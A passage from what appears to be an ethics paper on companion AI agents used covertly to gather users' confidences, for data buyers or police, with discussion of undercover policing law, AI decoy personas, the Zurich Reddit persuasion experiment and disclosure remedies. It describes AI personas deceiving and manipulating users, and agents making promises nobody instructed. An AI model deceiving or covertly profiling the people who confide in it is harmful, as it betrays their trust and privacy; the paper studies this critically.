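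Being able to exploit someone's vulnerability doesn't by itself create a special duty to her. A passenger who overhears a stranger's phone call on a train didn't ask to hear it, and probably owes the stranger little beyond ordinary decency. But the company sought out what it heard, by giving Sam a sympathetic manner and having it ask the questions, and it profits from the answers. Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, argues that people who talk to each other expect truthfulness and an interest in mutual understanding. Companion agents raise the same expectations, but most of the companies behind them have a strategic interest in learning more about the user. If a company encourages people to rely on these expectations, it is reasonable to hold the company to some of them.

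A man who poses as a priest, hears confessions in a village church and sells the villagers' secrets can't excuse himself by pointing out that he was never a priest, even if no sacrament took place. Nor can the company in case A excuse itself by saying that Sam was only software. Misusing friendship can wrong a particular person in the same way. The company wrongs Mara, who confided because it had invited her to, just as the false priest wrongs the villagers who confessed to him.

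Like the false priest, who doesn't take on all the duties of a real one, the company doesn't take on all the duties of a friend, so Mara can't demand that it be fond of her. How much it owes her depends on the kind of trust it invited, which may go well beyond trust that it will keep her secrets. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett mock Thomas's account as "the secrets view" and argue that friends become close by sharing what they care about, private or not. Friends also trust each other's judgement about what is good for them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a friend should normally step in when she sees the other harming herself. If Mara told a good friend that she had been describing her debts to an app, the friend might ask who else could read it. In case A, Sam can't give her that warning without working against the sale.

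A company that designs a commercial program to win people's trust has little standing to object that they are foolish to trust it, though perhaps some are. The objection is stronger when the company did not seek that trust. The maker of a program for drafting business letters, for example, owes less to a user who unexpectedly starts telling it about his marriage. But if the maker notices that many people do this and makes the program more sympathetic to encourage them, the maker has accepted the role of confidant.

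This duty also applies when no one had a hidden plan. If Character.AI offered people characters to confide in, it had a reason to protect what they confided, even after its circumstances changed.

### Warmth for money

Businesses have long been friendly for money, and hardly anyone objects. Waiters smile at people they may never see again, and some families pay a companion to visit an elderly parent. Lott and Hasselberger describe a paid escort "friend" as a friend only in a derived sense, but that doesn't make every such arrangement wrong.

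Some thinkers of the Scottish Enlightenment believed that commerce was good for friendship. According to Cometta, they were reacting to a society in which friendships among nobles and merchants seemed calculating. They hoped that keeping friendship out of business would let people choose their friends out of sympathy and affection. Badhwar similarly argues that commercial societies give friendship a more secure setting than any other developed form of society. Cometta doubts that the separation was ever so clean, partly because trust also makes trade easier. But to the extent that this defence of commerce works, it depends on people being able to tell when they are doing business, and they can't tell when a companion agent has a hidden buyer for its conversations.

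The table sets out conditions that plausibly make paid warmth innocent, and compares a waiter with Sam in two of the cases.

| Condition | Waiter | Sam in case A | Sam in case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer knows that the warmth is part of a business | Yes | Probably, in general terms | Yes |
| She knows what the business wants from her | Yes, payment for a meal | No | Yes |
| The warmth doesn't get her to give up things she would otherwise guard | Usually | No | Only if she knowingly agrees |
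| She can leave without losing much | Yes | Less easily as she grows attached | Less easily as she grows attached |

If the waiter sold an insurance company notes on what couples said about their marriages, his smile would look the same but would no longer be innocent. The diners would still know that he was working for money, but they would be wrong about what he was selling. Mara makes the same mistake in case A.

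Paid human companions often fail the last condition too, since an old man may come to depend on his visitor. That dependence doesn't make the visits wrong, but it is why people would be angrier with a visitor who took advantage of him than with a waiter who padded his bill. A companion agent is more like the visitor than the waiter, so a deployer can't justify its conduct merely by showing that it would be tolerated in a restaurant.

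People can also recognise when a company uses the language of friendship loosely. Cometta cites research in which Facebook users described only about a quarter of their "friends" on the site as actual friends. But Facebook profits from relationships between people, who can decide for themselves what to call each other. The company in case A also supplies the friend and decides what that friend will ask.

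### Playing along

Another defence treats Sam as a character in a story that Mara helps to write. On this view, she knows that nobody is really pleased to hear from her and enjoys the pretence as she would a novel. Lott and Hasselberger say that people can't be friends with AI agents but might reasonably treat them as fictional characters. They also distinguish software from the character it portrays, using an imaginary program called Lamentbot, which is trained on the Book of Job, Dostoyevsky and much else to portray someone in terrible misery so that therapists can practise responding to grief. The software may be running perfectly while the character suffers. A therapist who comforts Lamentbot understands this and isn't deceived.

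It is unclear how many users of companion apps are pretending in this way. Munn and Weijers cite a survey of 131 people from a Replika forum on Reddit, who scored an average of 4.22 out of 5 on a measure of how humanlike they found their companions. Forum members are probably more attached to their companions than most users are. Their answers are also compatible with pretence, since a reader can find a character in a novel lifelike and still know that she is invented.

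Suppose, though, that Mara is only playing along. She has agreed to pretend that Sam has feelings, but this doesn't give the company permission to hide what it does with her answers, because the sale of those answers isn't part of the pretence. Similarly, a theatre audience that agrees to pretend an actor is a prince hasn't agreed to let the theatre go through the coats in the cloakroom, and the management couldn't defend a theft by saying that everyone knew the play was fiction.

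Mara's side of the conversation isn't fiction either. Sam's bad day is invented, but Mara's salary is real, which is why the buyer pays to know it. The defence is stronger if the user also makes up her part. A user who tells Sam that she is a vampire may reveal something about her tastes, but little that a buyer could use against her.

A game might also include hidden purposes. People who play at being spies expect and want the other characters to lie about whom they work for. But they have agreed only to secrets within the game. If a character were collecting players' home addresses for an advertiser, that agreement would not excuse it.

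### Betrayals that nobody discovers

If Mara never learns about the sale, the company may say that what she doesn't know can't hurt her. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that betrayal can be bad for someone who never discovers it. If the company's saying were true, then when a man's friends betray him, laugh at him behind his back, and despise him while being polite to his face, it would be no misfortune for him unless he suffered from it. Nagel thinks the man would be unhappy to discover the betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it is painful, it would be hard to see why the pain was reasonable.

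Nagel argues that many things are good or bad for a person because of his history and possibilities, not how he feels at a given moment. He describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but it is a terrible misfortune for him, given who he was and could have been. Nagel therefore denies that every misfortune must happen at a definite time. On his view, the deception can be a misfortune for Mara even if she enjoyed every evening with Sam and nobody can say on which evening she became worse off.

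If Nagel is right, the company in case A harms Mara as well as wronging her, even if she never finds out. His view also affects who is to blame for her distress if she does find out. The company might accuse a journalist who exposed the sale of upsetting its users for no good reason. Nagel could reply that the journalist only told them about a misfortune they had already suffered.

Someone who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for us can reply that it is useful to find betrayal painful, even if undiscovered betrayals do no harm, because people who hate being betrayed are careful about whom they trust. This explains why people have the feeling, but it doesn't fully explain why the feeling seems reasonable when caution is no longer useful. A dying woman who learned that her closest friend had deceived her for years would have little reason to become more careful, but her grief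 would still make sense.

Nagel's example only partly fits Mara. The man's friends despise him, whereas Sam probably has no opinion of Mara, and perhaps nobody at the company knows her name. But Nagel counts deception as a misfortune alongside contempt and betrayal, and the company has deceived her. He also mentions a man who wastes his life cheerfully trying to communicate with asparagus plants. People who deny that programs can be friends may think Mara's evenings with Sam are a little like that. But that worry would be about the evenings themselves, and it would be just as serious if nobody sold anything.

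Mara can complain about the sale without relying on Nagel's theory, since the company can wrong her without making her life worse. If the theory is right, she also has less reason to be glad of those evenings than she thinks.

### Friendship in cases A to D

In case A, the company uses friendship merely as a means, because it wants the confidences people share with friends without taking on a friend's duty to protect them. Mara's complaint holds whether or not a program can be a friend.

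Mara learns what the company wants in case B only if she reads the notice, so Sam's warmth still differs from a waiter's. The company has also invited her to confide every evening but warned her against it only once, in a place where she was unlikely to look. If the false priest had pinned a notice about his sales to the back of the church door, the villagers would have been right not to accept it as an excuse.

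In case C, the company still uses friendship as a means, but not merely as a means if it accepts Mara's refusals and keeps to the uses it has explained. The explanations may spoil the friendship for her, as Smith's honesty spoiled his visit to the hospital. That would be a loss, but she could decide for herself whether Sam was still worth talking to. The company may also owe her something if it later wants to shut Sam down. Munn and Weijers think losing such a friendship can be a significant harm, and the company would have encouraged her to form it.

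In case D, the police invite Mara's trust to use it against her if she turns out to belong to the group. The company in case A may not care what happens to her, but the police may be trying to put her in prison. If she is innocent, they might close the file without telling her, and on Nagel's view she would have suffered a misfortune she never had the chance to complain about. The police would also have to explain why they gave her a friend instead of questioning her neighbours or watching her house.

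## Covert use by police, intelligence services and researchers

The company in case A could tell Mara about the sale and keep running Sam, though it would get fewer answers. The police in case D have a better purpose, but warning the user would defeat it. They therefore can't solve the problem by telling her, and have to show that they are justified in deceiving her.

Even if they can, Mara may still have a complaint. Firefighters may rightly break down a neighbour's door to reach a burning house, but somebody owes the neighbour a new door. But if a passer-by knocks down a man who is trying to stab someone, the attacker can't demand compensation for his torn coat. Whether Mara is more like the neighbour or the attacker depends largely on what she has done.

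### Invented children and invented activists

Police deceived people in this way long before they had chatbots. *Being watched* (Loftus, 2024) distinguishes undercover officers, who deal with people face to face while hiding that they are police, from more distant methods such as telephone tapping. A companion agent resembles the undercover officer in that it takes part in the conversation.

In 2013 the Dutch branch of the children's charity Terre des Hommes searched for adults who paid to watch the sexual abuse of children by webcam. Its researchers entered chat rooms as Sweetie, a computer-animated ten-year-old Filipina. Over ten weeks more than 20,000 people approached her, and the charity gave police information on about 1,000 of them, from 71 countries. The charity said its researchers asked for nothing the adults had not already offered. An Australian court convicted one of the men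 the following year. People typed Sweetie's messages, but the charity later commissioned a chatbot to write them so that a small team could deal with many more adults. Lawyers disagreed about whether someone commits an offence when the child doesn't exist, and in 2019 the Netherlands extended its law on online grooming to cover virtual children.

Wired and 404 Media revealed in April 2025 that Massive Blue, an American company, sells police forces AI personas that talk to suspects on social media and in chat apps. According to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025), which summarises their reporting, the uses include stings against people seeking sex with minors, but also gathering intelligence from protesters and activists. One persona in the company's material was a lonely, divorced 36-year-old woman interested in baking and activism. She is much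 closer to Sam than Sweetie was, because a protester might talk to her for company without any thought of breaking the law.

There is little sign of what the police got for their money. Criminal Legal News reports that the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, had made no arrests after six months and nearly half a million dollars, although his office was following a lead in an arson case. Six months may be too short to judge the product, and outsiders can't easily judge it anyway, because the county rejected the journalist Jason Koebler's public records request, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, for training materials and other records. KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) described a company offering such personas to departments across the United States, and raised concerns about the constitutional protection of speech and assembly. Those concerns have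 a precedent in Memphis, where police once ran a Facebook account for an invented protester, "Bob Smith", to connect with local activists.

The other uses reported in 2026 mostly concern child abuse. In April, investigators in Douglas County, Colorado, placed advertisements posing as 14-year-old girls, using AI-generated images. According to Axios' *Number of child predator cases stuns investigators* (2026), hundreds of people responded. Five men came to a hotel expecting to meet a minor, and the operation produced ten criminal cases in two days. The investigators wait for adults to start the conversation, and a prosecutor reads the messages to check that each suspect knows the supposed age. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) describes officers who altered photographs of themselves, partly to avoid using pictures of real children. In October,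 *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child to Lure Out a Suspected Predator* (Cole, 2026) reported the arrest of a school maintenance worker who had allegedly tried to meet a fictitious 15-year-old boy.

In Colorado and Connecticut, officers used AI to create the decoys' faces but handled the conversations themselves, so these decoys are not companion agents in the full sense. Private individuals can also run such decoys. OECD's *AI-Generated Minor Persona Used to Expose Suspected Pedophile in France* (2026) records that a streamer used AI to give himself the appearance and voice of an adolescent girl, which led to the detention of a 66-year-old former sports teacher. Unlike the police, a streamer has an audience to entertain and no prosecutor reading the messages.

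### Whether a suspect can lose the right to complain

In *The Ethics of Undercover Policing* (2022), the philosopher Christopher Nathan argues that people's own actions can make them liable to deception and manipulation. A liable person has forfeited a right, so others do not wrong him if they breach it within certain limits. Nathan takes the idea from the ethics of self-defence, where many philosophers think an attacker forfeits his right not to be hurt, provided that hurting him is necessary to stop the attack and proportionate to the harm he threatens.

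*Review of "The Ethics of Undercover Policing"*, in *Criminal Law and Philosophy*, explains Nathan's view with an invented case. Derek runs a ruthless criminal organisation. Paul, an undercover officer, spends months becoming his trusted adviser and collects the evidence to convict him. On this view, Derek has no complaint. But suppose Paul rises faster by manipulating Derek's mother, who thinks her son's business is legitimate and has forfeited no rights. Paul may still be justified if deceiving her is a much lesser evil than letting the organisation continue, but he can do less to her than to Derek, and she may be entitled to some reparation.

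Nathan offers the liability account in place of three other justifications. A consequentialist would add up the benefits and harms, which leaves no basic difference between deceiving Derek and deceiving his mother. Another approach appeals to consent, but Derek never gave any. The third is the "dirty hands" view, on which the police do wrong even when they are right to act. Nathan objects that this puts wrongdoing at the centre of police work, and that officers who believe it may become more secretive in an already secretive job. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2024), in *Policing, undercover policing and ‘dirty hands’*, reply that a version of the view can survive his criticism. The dirty hands view captures something that liability leaves out, because an officer who has been a criminal's friend for a year may feel that he has treated the man badly, and he isn't obviously mistaken.

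The reviewer mainly objects that Nathan ties liability too closely to threats of harm. Suppose a man hacks into a group that sells images of child abuse and copies them for his own use. He pays the group nothing, so he may not increase the danger to any child, yet it seems absurd that he could complain about a detective's lies. A scheme to evade a million dollars in tax is a similar case, because each member of the public loses a negligible amount. The reviewer suggests that people can become liable by taking part in activities the state has good reason to forbid, even if their own part does no traceable harm.

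The analogy with self-defence also doesn't fit the police's aim. Suppose Paul found a computer logged into all of Derek's accounts and could ruin the organisation by emptying them. If only defence justified his deception, he would have to stop deceiving Derek at that point, since he could avert the threat without more lies. But an undercover officer would normally carry on, because he wants to bring Derek to court. The reviewer therefore thinks that what criminals deserve may do more to justify undercover work than the threat they pose. This would also explain why Paul may not kill Derek, although people may sometimes kill in self-defence, since punishing a murderer matters less than preventing a murder and so justifies less harm.

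The dispute matters less for case D than it might seem, because on all of these accounts an innocent woman has forfeited nothing. She poses no threat, has joined in no forbidden activity and deserves no punishment. The accounts disagree about how much the police may do to a guilty woman.

### Three versions of Mara

Suppose first that Mara does belong to the group, and that it extorts money from shopkeepers. She is then liable to a good deal of deception, and if Sam gets her to name the man who collects the payments, she can hardly say that the police have wronged her. She has forfeited her claim to honesty about matters that bear on the extortion, but not all her privacy. She talks to Sam every night, and she will tell it about her marriage and her sister's illness long before she mentions the shopkeepers. If the police keep those conversations, or have Sam deepen her dependence on it after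 they have their evidence, Mara has a complaint despite her guilt, and so does her sister, like Derek's mother.

Suppose that Mara is innocent but the police have good reason to suspect her. She rented her garage to a man who turned out to be a member, and her number is in his phone. This evidence doesn't seem to make her liable, because evidence can point to a person who has done nothing. A man whose twin robs banks doesn't lose any rights when a witness picks out his photograph. It would be different if Mara had knowingly helped create the suspicion, for instance by lying to detectives to protect her tenant. Otherwise she is in the neighbour's position. The police may be justified in deceiving her, but only because the alternative is worse, and they owe her something afterwards.

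The police switch Sam on because they don't yet know which of these women they are dealing with. They need a justification that would hold even if she were innocent. Discovering later that she is guilty can't justify their decision retrospectively, and affects only what she can complain about. So a police force can act permissibly and still wrong Mara. It can also act recklessly but happen to deceive only someone who was liable to be deceived.

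In the third version, the police have no evidence about Mara. They offer Sam free to everyone in her district and wait to see who mentions the extortion. The nearest familiar practice is stopping drivers at random to test their breath, which many people accept. But a breath test is short and open, and reveals one fact about the driver's fitness to drive, while Sam would spend months learning everything its users cared to tell a friend. The police would have no particular reason to listen to Mara, and would have done little to find out whether ordinary detective work would be enough, though they might argue that the harm to each innocent person is small and the benefit to the district large.

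### Kate Wilson and Mark Kennedy

A British case shows how judges apply such tests to friendship. Kate Wilson, an environmental and political activist, moved to Nottingham in October 2003 and soon met a man who called himself Mark Stone. They had a sexual relationship until she left for Barcelona in February 2005, and they remained close friends. In October 2010 it emerged that he was Mark Kennedy, a married police officer with children. His superiors had sent him to infiltrate a centre where campaigners met. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Landmark ‘Spycops’ Judgment Finds Multiple Human Rights Violations By The Police* reports that Kennedy had sexual relationships with at least 11 women while undercover.

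Wilson took her case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert powers in the United Kingdom. By the time its panel, Boyd, Zellick and Lieven (2021), gave judgment, the police had accepted that Kennedy subjected Wilson to inhuman and degrading treatment by deceiving her into the relationship, that this deception grossly violated her right to a private life, and that using it to gather intelligence interfered with her freedom of expression. But they maintained that the deployment itself had been necessary.

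Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the state must show that an intrusion into private life meets a "pressing social need", and an operation can fail this test even if the police conduct it gently. Judges ask whether the aim is important enough to limit a basic right, whether the method serves that aim, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. They then ask whether the intrusion is proportionate, meaning its effect on the person does not outweigh the likely benefit.

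This one failed on both counts, even leaving the sex aside. The panel called the evidence of need "thin". Wilson had no criminal convictions, and the paperwork did not separate serious crime from the ordinary policing of protests. According to a form from May 2006, the police were watching her because she was well connected and her trust in Kennedy had allowed him to use her as a reference with leading activists. They were plainly using her as a means, and they scarcely claimed that she had done anything to deserve it.

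The dates matter for case D because the police first named Wilson as a subject of surveillance in May 2005, three months after her sexual relationship with Kennedy ended. The finding that they had no adequate reason to intrude on her therefore covers years when Kennedy was only her friend.

The panel also found that the operation had violated her freedom of assembly. Kennedy had influenced her political decisions, for example by dissuading her from a trip to support the democracy movement in Myanmar. The panel found discrimination too, because the failure to prevent such relationships overwhelmingly affected women. In its press summary, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2021) stressed that the authorisations themselves were fatally flawed, so the case was not just about "a renegade police officer".

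But the panel held that the legal scheme for undercover policing as a whole met a pressing social need, and accepted that infiltration might sometimes be necessary even if it greatly intruded on people with no part in any crime. On that reasoning, the police could justify deceiving Mara if they reasonably suspected her, but it would be much harder to justify giving Sam to a whole district, or befriending Mara because she knows people who interest them.

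### Where the comparison with a machine holds

A police force that used Sam instead of a human officer like Kennedy could repeat much of what went wrong in Nottingham. The authorisations there were so broad that they set no real limit, nobody seriously reconsidered whether the operation was still needed, and it drew in friends and relatives. Sam could also talk Mara out of a trip.

The judgment showed that the rules of the time were oddly stricter about hidden microphones than about undercover officers. To hide a microphone in a suspected drug dealer's car, police had to be investigating serious crime and get approval from an outside commissioner. They could put an undercover officer in the passenger seat, even one wearing a recorder, without meeting either requirement. Boyd and colleagues noted that Parliament had since tightened the rules, but thought that undercover operations were at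 least as intrusive as the more strictly controlled methods. The difference would matter even more with a companion agent, which records every word like a hidden microphone and also chooses the next question like an undercover officer.

The comparison fails most clearly on bodily violation. The police conceded that Kennedy had invaded Wilson's bodily integrity and sexual autonomy, and Sam can't do anything comparable. In case D, Mara also knows that Sam is a program, so she is mistaken about its purpose but not about what it is. Personas like Massive Blue's pose as humans, which makes them more like Kennedy. Another woman, whom the judgment calls Lisa, spent six of her child-bearing years with him. Someone who turned down other partners for such a persona might also lose years, though without the bodily violation.

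A program like Sam could be easier or harder to supervise than an officer like Kennedy. Kennedy had no authority to sleep with anyone, and the panel thought his superiors had either been negligent or tolerated his conduct because it was useful. Sam has no desires of its own to pursue, although companion agents do sometimes make promises that nobody instructed them to make. In Wilson's case, logs for the first months were missing, and Kennedy's supervising officer admitted deleting and amending entries in others. A program could give a judge a complete transcript, which would be an advantage if a judge read it, but the police would then also hold everything an innocent person had confided.

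### Entrapment by a friend

Police entrap someone when they induce him to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Mike Lawlor, a criminal justice professor and former prosecutor quoted in *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*, compares the Connecticut stings to an officer posing as a drug dealer on a street corner. If a driver pulls up and asks the price, the officer has not entrapped him, because the driver was already inclined to buy. By the same reasoning, an officer who lies about their age online does not entrap a suspect who is told he is talking to a child and continues.

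The US Supreme Court limited how far the government may go in inducing a crime in a case with an uncomfortable resemblance to companion agents. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought two magazines of nude boys when it was legal to do so. For 26 months, government agents wrote to him under the names of invented organisations and an invented pen pal, whose replies reflected his interests. He eventually ordered an illegal magazine. In 1992 the court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to break the law before the government first contacted him. English courts put more weight on the conduct of the police. They ask whether officers did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime, and are suspicious of officers who test people at random.

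In case D, Sam only gathers information, so it entraps nobody. But suppose the police want firmer evidence and have Sam ask whether Mara could keep a parcel for someone it knows. She suspects that something is wrong with the parcel but agrees anyway, because Sam has been good to her and she hates to disappoint it. She may have committed an offence, but she has mainly shown that she is loyal to her friends, as most people are. The police can't rely on Nathan's argument here if she posed no threat and planned no crime until they arranged one.

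The danger grows if a police force improves its agents based on their results, as a company might. The version of Sam with the most arrests might be good at finding criminals or at leading people into crime, and the arrest figures would look the same. Colorado's rules, which require the adult to start the conversation and a prosecutor to read it, are a sensible protection, though reading the messages takes up time that the agent was meant to save.

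### One officer, thousands of friends

Kennedy worked undercover for about six years under a supervisor. Such operations are so expensive that a police force has to choose its targets, so most people never meet an undercover officer, whatever the law allows. The Marshall Project observes that police intentions have not changed, but that the new tools are "more convincing, cheap and scalable". When befriending one more person costs almost nothing, only rules can protect most people from being targeted.

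Large searches also produce many mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents talk to 100,000 people, of whom 100 belong to a criminal group, and that they flag 90% of the members and only 1% of everyone else. They would flag 90 members and 999 innocent people, so about eleven in twelve suspects would be innocent. A detective who investigated one of these people would also have months of private conversation to search for something suspicious.

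The effects would also reach people who were never flagged. After Kennedy's exposure, Wilson found it hard to take part in group protest, and large political gatherings made her anxious enough to leave. If people knew that any companion might be run by the police, many with no connection to an investigation would stop confiding in one. That would be a loss to people who have nobody else to talk to and have done nothing to forfeit a confidant, even if some would consider it minor.

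Deceiving people on a large scale is much less worrying when the agent is a decoy. An adult who goes to a place where children gather and makes sexual remarks to what he takes to be a ten-year-old has made himself a legitimate target. A thousand Sweeties would mostly deceive adults like him, not lonely people as a thousand Sams would. The number of adults who approached the first Sweetie also suggests that a small team can't keep up.

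Courts can correct some abuses, but only when a case reaches them. The panel in Wilson's case relied on a police inspectorate report, which had noted that Kennedy's unit had little reason to expect a judge to examine its methods because it collected general intelligence, not evidence for trials. Intelligence services are usually in the same position. The philosopher Cécile Fabre defends espionage as a way to protect people from violations of their fundamental rights. This might justify a friendly agent that gets an official who is planning an attack to talk, but it would not justify one that befriends the official's daughter for practice, or a nation's students in case one of them becomes important. If a service did either, probably nobody outside it would know.

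### Research on people who have not agreed to it

Researchers sometimes have the same difficulty as the police, because people who know what an experiment is testing may behave differently. But researchers can't argue that their subjects are liable to be deceived, since the subjects have done nothing to forfeit a right to honesty. Ethics rules therefore allow deception only under certain conditions. The American Psychological Association's code permits it if the study has significant value and no honest method would work, and forbids it if the research is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. The code also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can (debriefing) and let people withdraw their data. US federal rules let an ethics board waive consent only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver, and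 meets several other conditions.

Researchers can work within such limits, as Zhan and colleagues did in their trial, whose participants had agreed to be studied and learned its real purpose at the end. Some experimenters go further and ask people beforehand to accept that they may be misled. This partly answers the Kantian worry that nobody can agree to be deceived, since people who buy tickets to a magic show agree to it without knowing how the magician will deceive them.

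404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed in April 2025 that University of Zurich researchers had secretly placed AI accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, using personas that included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. BGR reports that the AI also tailored its arguments to what users had previously written on Reddit.

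According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. The draft also said that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers defended the study as so important that it had to be done "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

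The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when it was over, and complained to the university. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the idea that manipulating people without consent was low risk. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action. 404 Media reports that the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not binding. According to Vice, the researchers later agreed not to publish, and the university promised stricter review.

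The researchers' subject was important. It is useful to know that programs can pass as people and change minds, and laboratory volunteers might have been more suspicious. But the researchers could have learned a good deal from volunteers, and they did not need to invent a rape to answer their question. A real survivor may have replied with something she had told few others. The accounts posted comments and did not keep anyone company for months, so this was not case D, but it relied on the same kind of trust. The debriefing was also weak, because the researchers went through the moderators, and a notice on a forum reaches only the people who read it.

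iAfrica reports that the instructions to the AI models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. This is hard to excuse on any theory. Whoever wrote the statement presumably thought the models would be less likely to comply without it.

Still, the police could adopt researchers' practice of debriefing. If Mara turns out to be innocent, they could tell her what Sam was, destroy what it recorded and give her a way to complain. They may reply that this would expose their methods, or that it would be kinder not to tell her. Protecting their methods can justify a delay, but any deceiver could claim that silence is kinder. German law already requires the authorities to notify people after many covert measures, including the use of undercover officers, once doing so no longer endangers the investigation or anyone's safety.

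## What disclosure, separation of advertising and duties of loyalty can repair

Police who use an agent like Sam can tell an innocent person about it only afterwards, but a company can tell its users before they answer. Lawmakers who have dealt with companion agents have mostly asked for some kind of notice. Two other proposals go further, one by keeping advertising out of friendly conversations and the other by making companies owe loyalty to the people who confide in their products.

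### Where the notice appears

The company that runs Sam could label it as an AI, describe the sale in a privacy policy, or tell Mara, just before she answers a question, what her answer is for.

The label helps people who would otherwise be mistaken about what Sam is. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, some from people and some from a chatbot. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, its sales fell by about 80%.

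But Mara already knows that Sam is a program, so she would learn nothing from the label, and it might make her less careful. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. These participants may have felt that nobody was judging them. In case A that feeling would be misplaced, because the answers go to a buyer, and a truthful label could help the company collect them.

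A policy notice states the purpose, but few people read it. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Almost everyone missed the clauses in the terms of service that let the network share data with employers and claim a user's first-born child as payment. Such a notice still has some use. Journalists and regulators read policies, so Mara might hear about the sale from a newspaper, and a company that has put the sale in writing can't later deny it.

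Even people who read a notice may forget it by the time it matters. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Idris Adjerid, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues told some students that only other students would see their answers to personal questions, and told others that teachers would see them too. The second group disclosed less, but a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions removed the difference. If a notice can lose its effect that quickly, a policy Mara accepted last year will hardly affect what she says tonight. The explanation in case C comes at the best time, immediately before the question.

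Good timing doesn't guarantee that a notice works. "Sponsored" labels did little in the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Salvi and colleagues. But those labels identified advertising, and people may pay more attention to a notice of who will receive a fact about their health.

Disclosure may also make it harder for users to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain (2013) found that when advisers admitted a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because turning it down now looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. This suggests that in case C the app could show the explanation in a separate box, so that Mara would not feel she was rebuffing Sam, and give her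 until the next day to withdraw an answer.

With those changes, a statement at the moment of asking would remove the deception about what the answer is for and bring Mara's consent close to valid. It would not protect her sister, who never sees the statement. It also would not stop the company from inferring Mara's income from her other remarks, or from saving its health questions for nights when she is grieving. After a hundred evenings, she might dismiss the statement without reading it, as people do with cookie banners.

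### Figueroa's separation of friendship and commerce

Figueroa proposes a remedy that relies less on users' attention. Lawmakers would prohibit undisclosed promotion in affectionate conversations, and companions' dialogue would contain no advertising, even if it is labelled. This includes anything the character appears to recommend on its own.

The worry is that people are less sceptical with a companion than in a shop. If someone says she feels ugly and the reply recommends a face cream in a caring tone, she may not recognise the advertisement, even if every fact about the cream is true. Figueroa finds the same concern in existing American law. For example, after a traveller pays for a flight, a page that looks like part of the checkout might offer her insurance. If she accepts, she authorises the airline to pass her card details to another company. Congress restricted such sales in 2010.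 In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, objected to a cartoon camel that advertised cigarettes. Figueroa reads this as a case against selling disguised as children's entertainment.

Figueroa also complains that data protection law has taught lawyers to treat worries about dependency and persuasion as questions of notice and consent. Figueroa quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who observes that AI can manipulate people even when they know it is a simulation. Separating advertising from conversation would help a user who has read every notice and still can't resist a friendly agent's suggestion.

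The proposal is harder to apply to an app that is itself a commercial service. Figueroa's main example is the blurred selfie that Replika offered Claire Boine after sixteen messages, within three minutes of her downloading the app, which she had set to friendship. The company was selling its own subscription, so no outside advertiser was involved. A rule against all commercial talk would prevent such offers, but it would also have stopped the Replika agent Hope from honestly answering what romance would cost. A more workable rule would let an agent answer questions about price and require the company to put its own offers on a separate page, so that the character doesn't make them.

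Separating advertising from friendship would require little of an agent that only sells. Customers expect a mattress shop's chat assistant to recommend mattresses, and they have no private friendship with it to protect from commerce, so it would only have to keep looking like a shop's assistant. ELLEgirlBuddy, which promoted its magazine in the character of a teenage friend, would have failed this requirement. Separation is most difficult for general assistants, because a user may ask the same program about hiking boots and later about her divorce. The company would have to separate topics within one conversation, and people change topics without warning.

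A ban on advertisements within the conversation would also cost companies money. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that fewer than 5% of companion users pay for a subscription, which puts companies under pressure to sell advertising. If they couldn't, some would charge everyone, and lonely people with little money might lose their companions. But companies could still place advertisements beside the conversation. Rijo cites a forecast that more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 would go to advertisements next to AI content, which suggests that separation might cost less than companies fear.

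A ban on promotion has a more serious limit for covert profiling, because Sam promotes nothing in case A. The company could keep every advertisement out of the conversation and still sell what Mara said in it. Figueroa's objection to using intimate conversations for commercial targeting extends to that sale, but a ban on promotion does not. Lawmakers would need a second rule on how companies use and share what users say. The Utah Code (2025) has one for mental health chatbots. A company must identify any advertisement in the chat and disclose who sponsored it, and may not use what someone types to decide which products to advertise to them. The law also forbids selling or sharing identifiable health information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. It protects adults as well as children, but it covers only chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide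 therapy, and Sam claims only to be a friend.

### Whether a company can be loyal

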